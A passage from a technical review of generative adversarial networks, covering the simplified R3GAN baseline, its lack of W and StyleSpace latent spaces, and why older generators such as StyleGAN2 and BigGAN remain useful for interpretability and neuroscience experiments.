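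GANs have also continued to improve. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presented R3GAN, a simplified baseline. Its loss compares each generated image with a real one and penalises steep gradients in the discriminator on both kinds of image. This made training stable enough to drop StyleGAN2's special features, and R3GAN still beat StyleGAN2 on portraits and several other datasets. The simplification is a drawback for explaining classifiers, though, because the dropped features include the mapping network and the styles. R3GAN therefore has neither W nor StyleSpace, the two spaces in which researchers have found the most separable attributes.

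Older GANs therefore remain useful where the code matters more than image quality. He and Gori's 2026 method for comparing two sets of medical images relies on StyleGAN2. Wang and Ponce used BigGAN and the fc6 generator for their 2026 experiments on monkeys, where a search without gradients has to find a good image within a few dozen generations. This search is feasible with a code of 256 or 4,096 numbers, but would be much harder with the 196,608 numbers of a diffusion model's starting noise.
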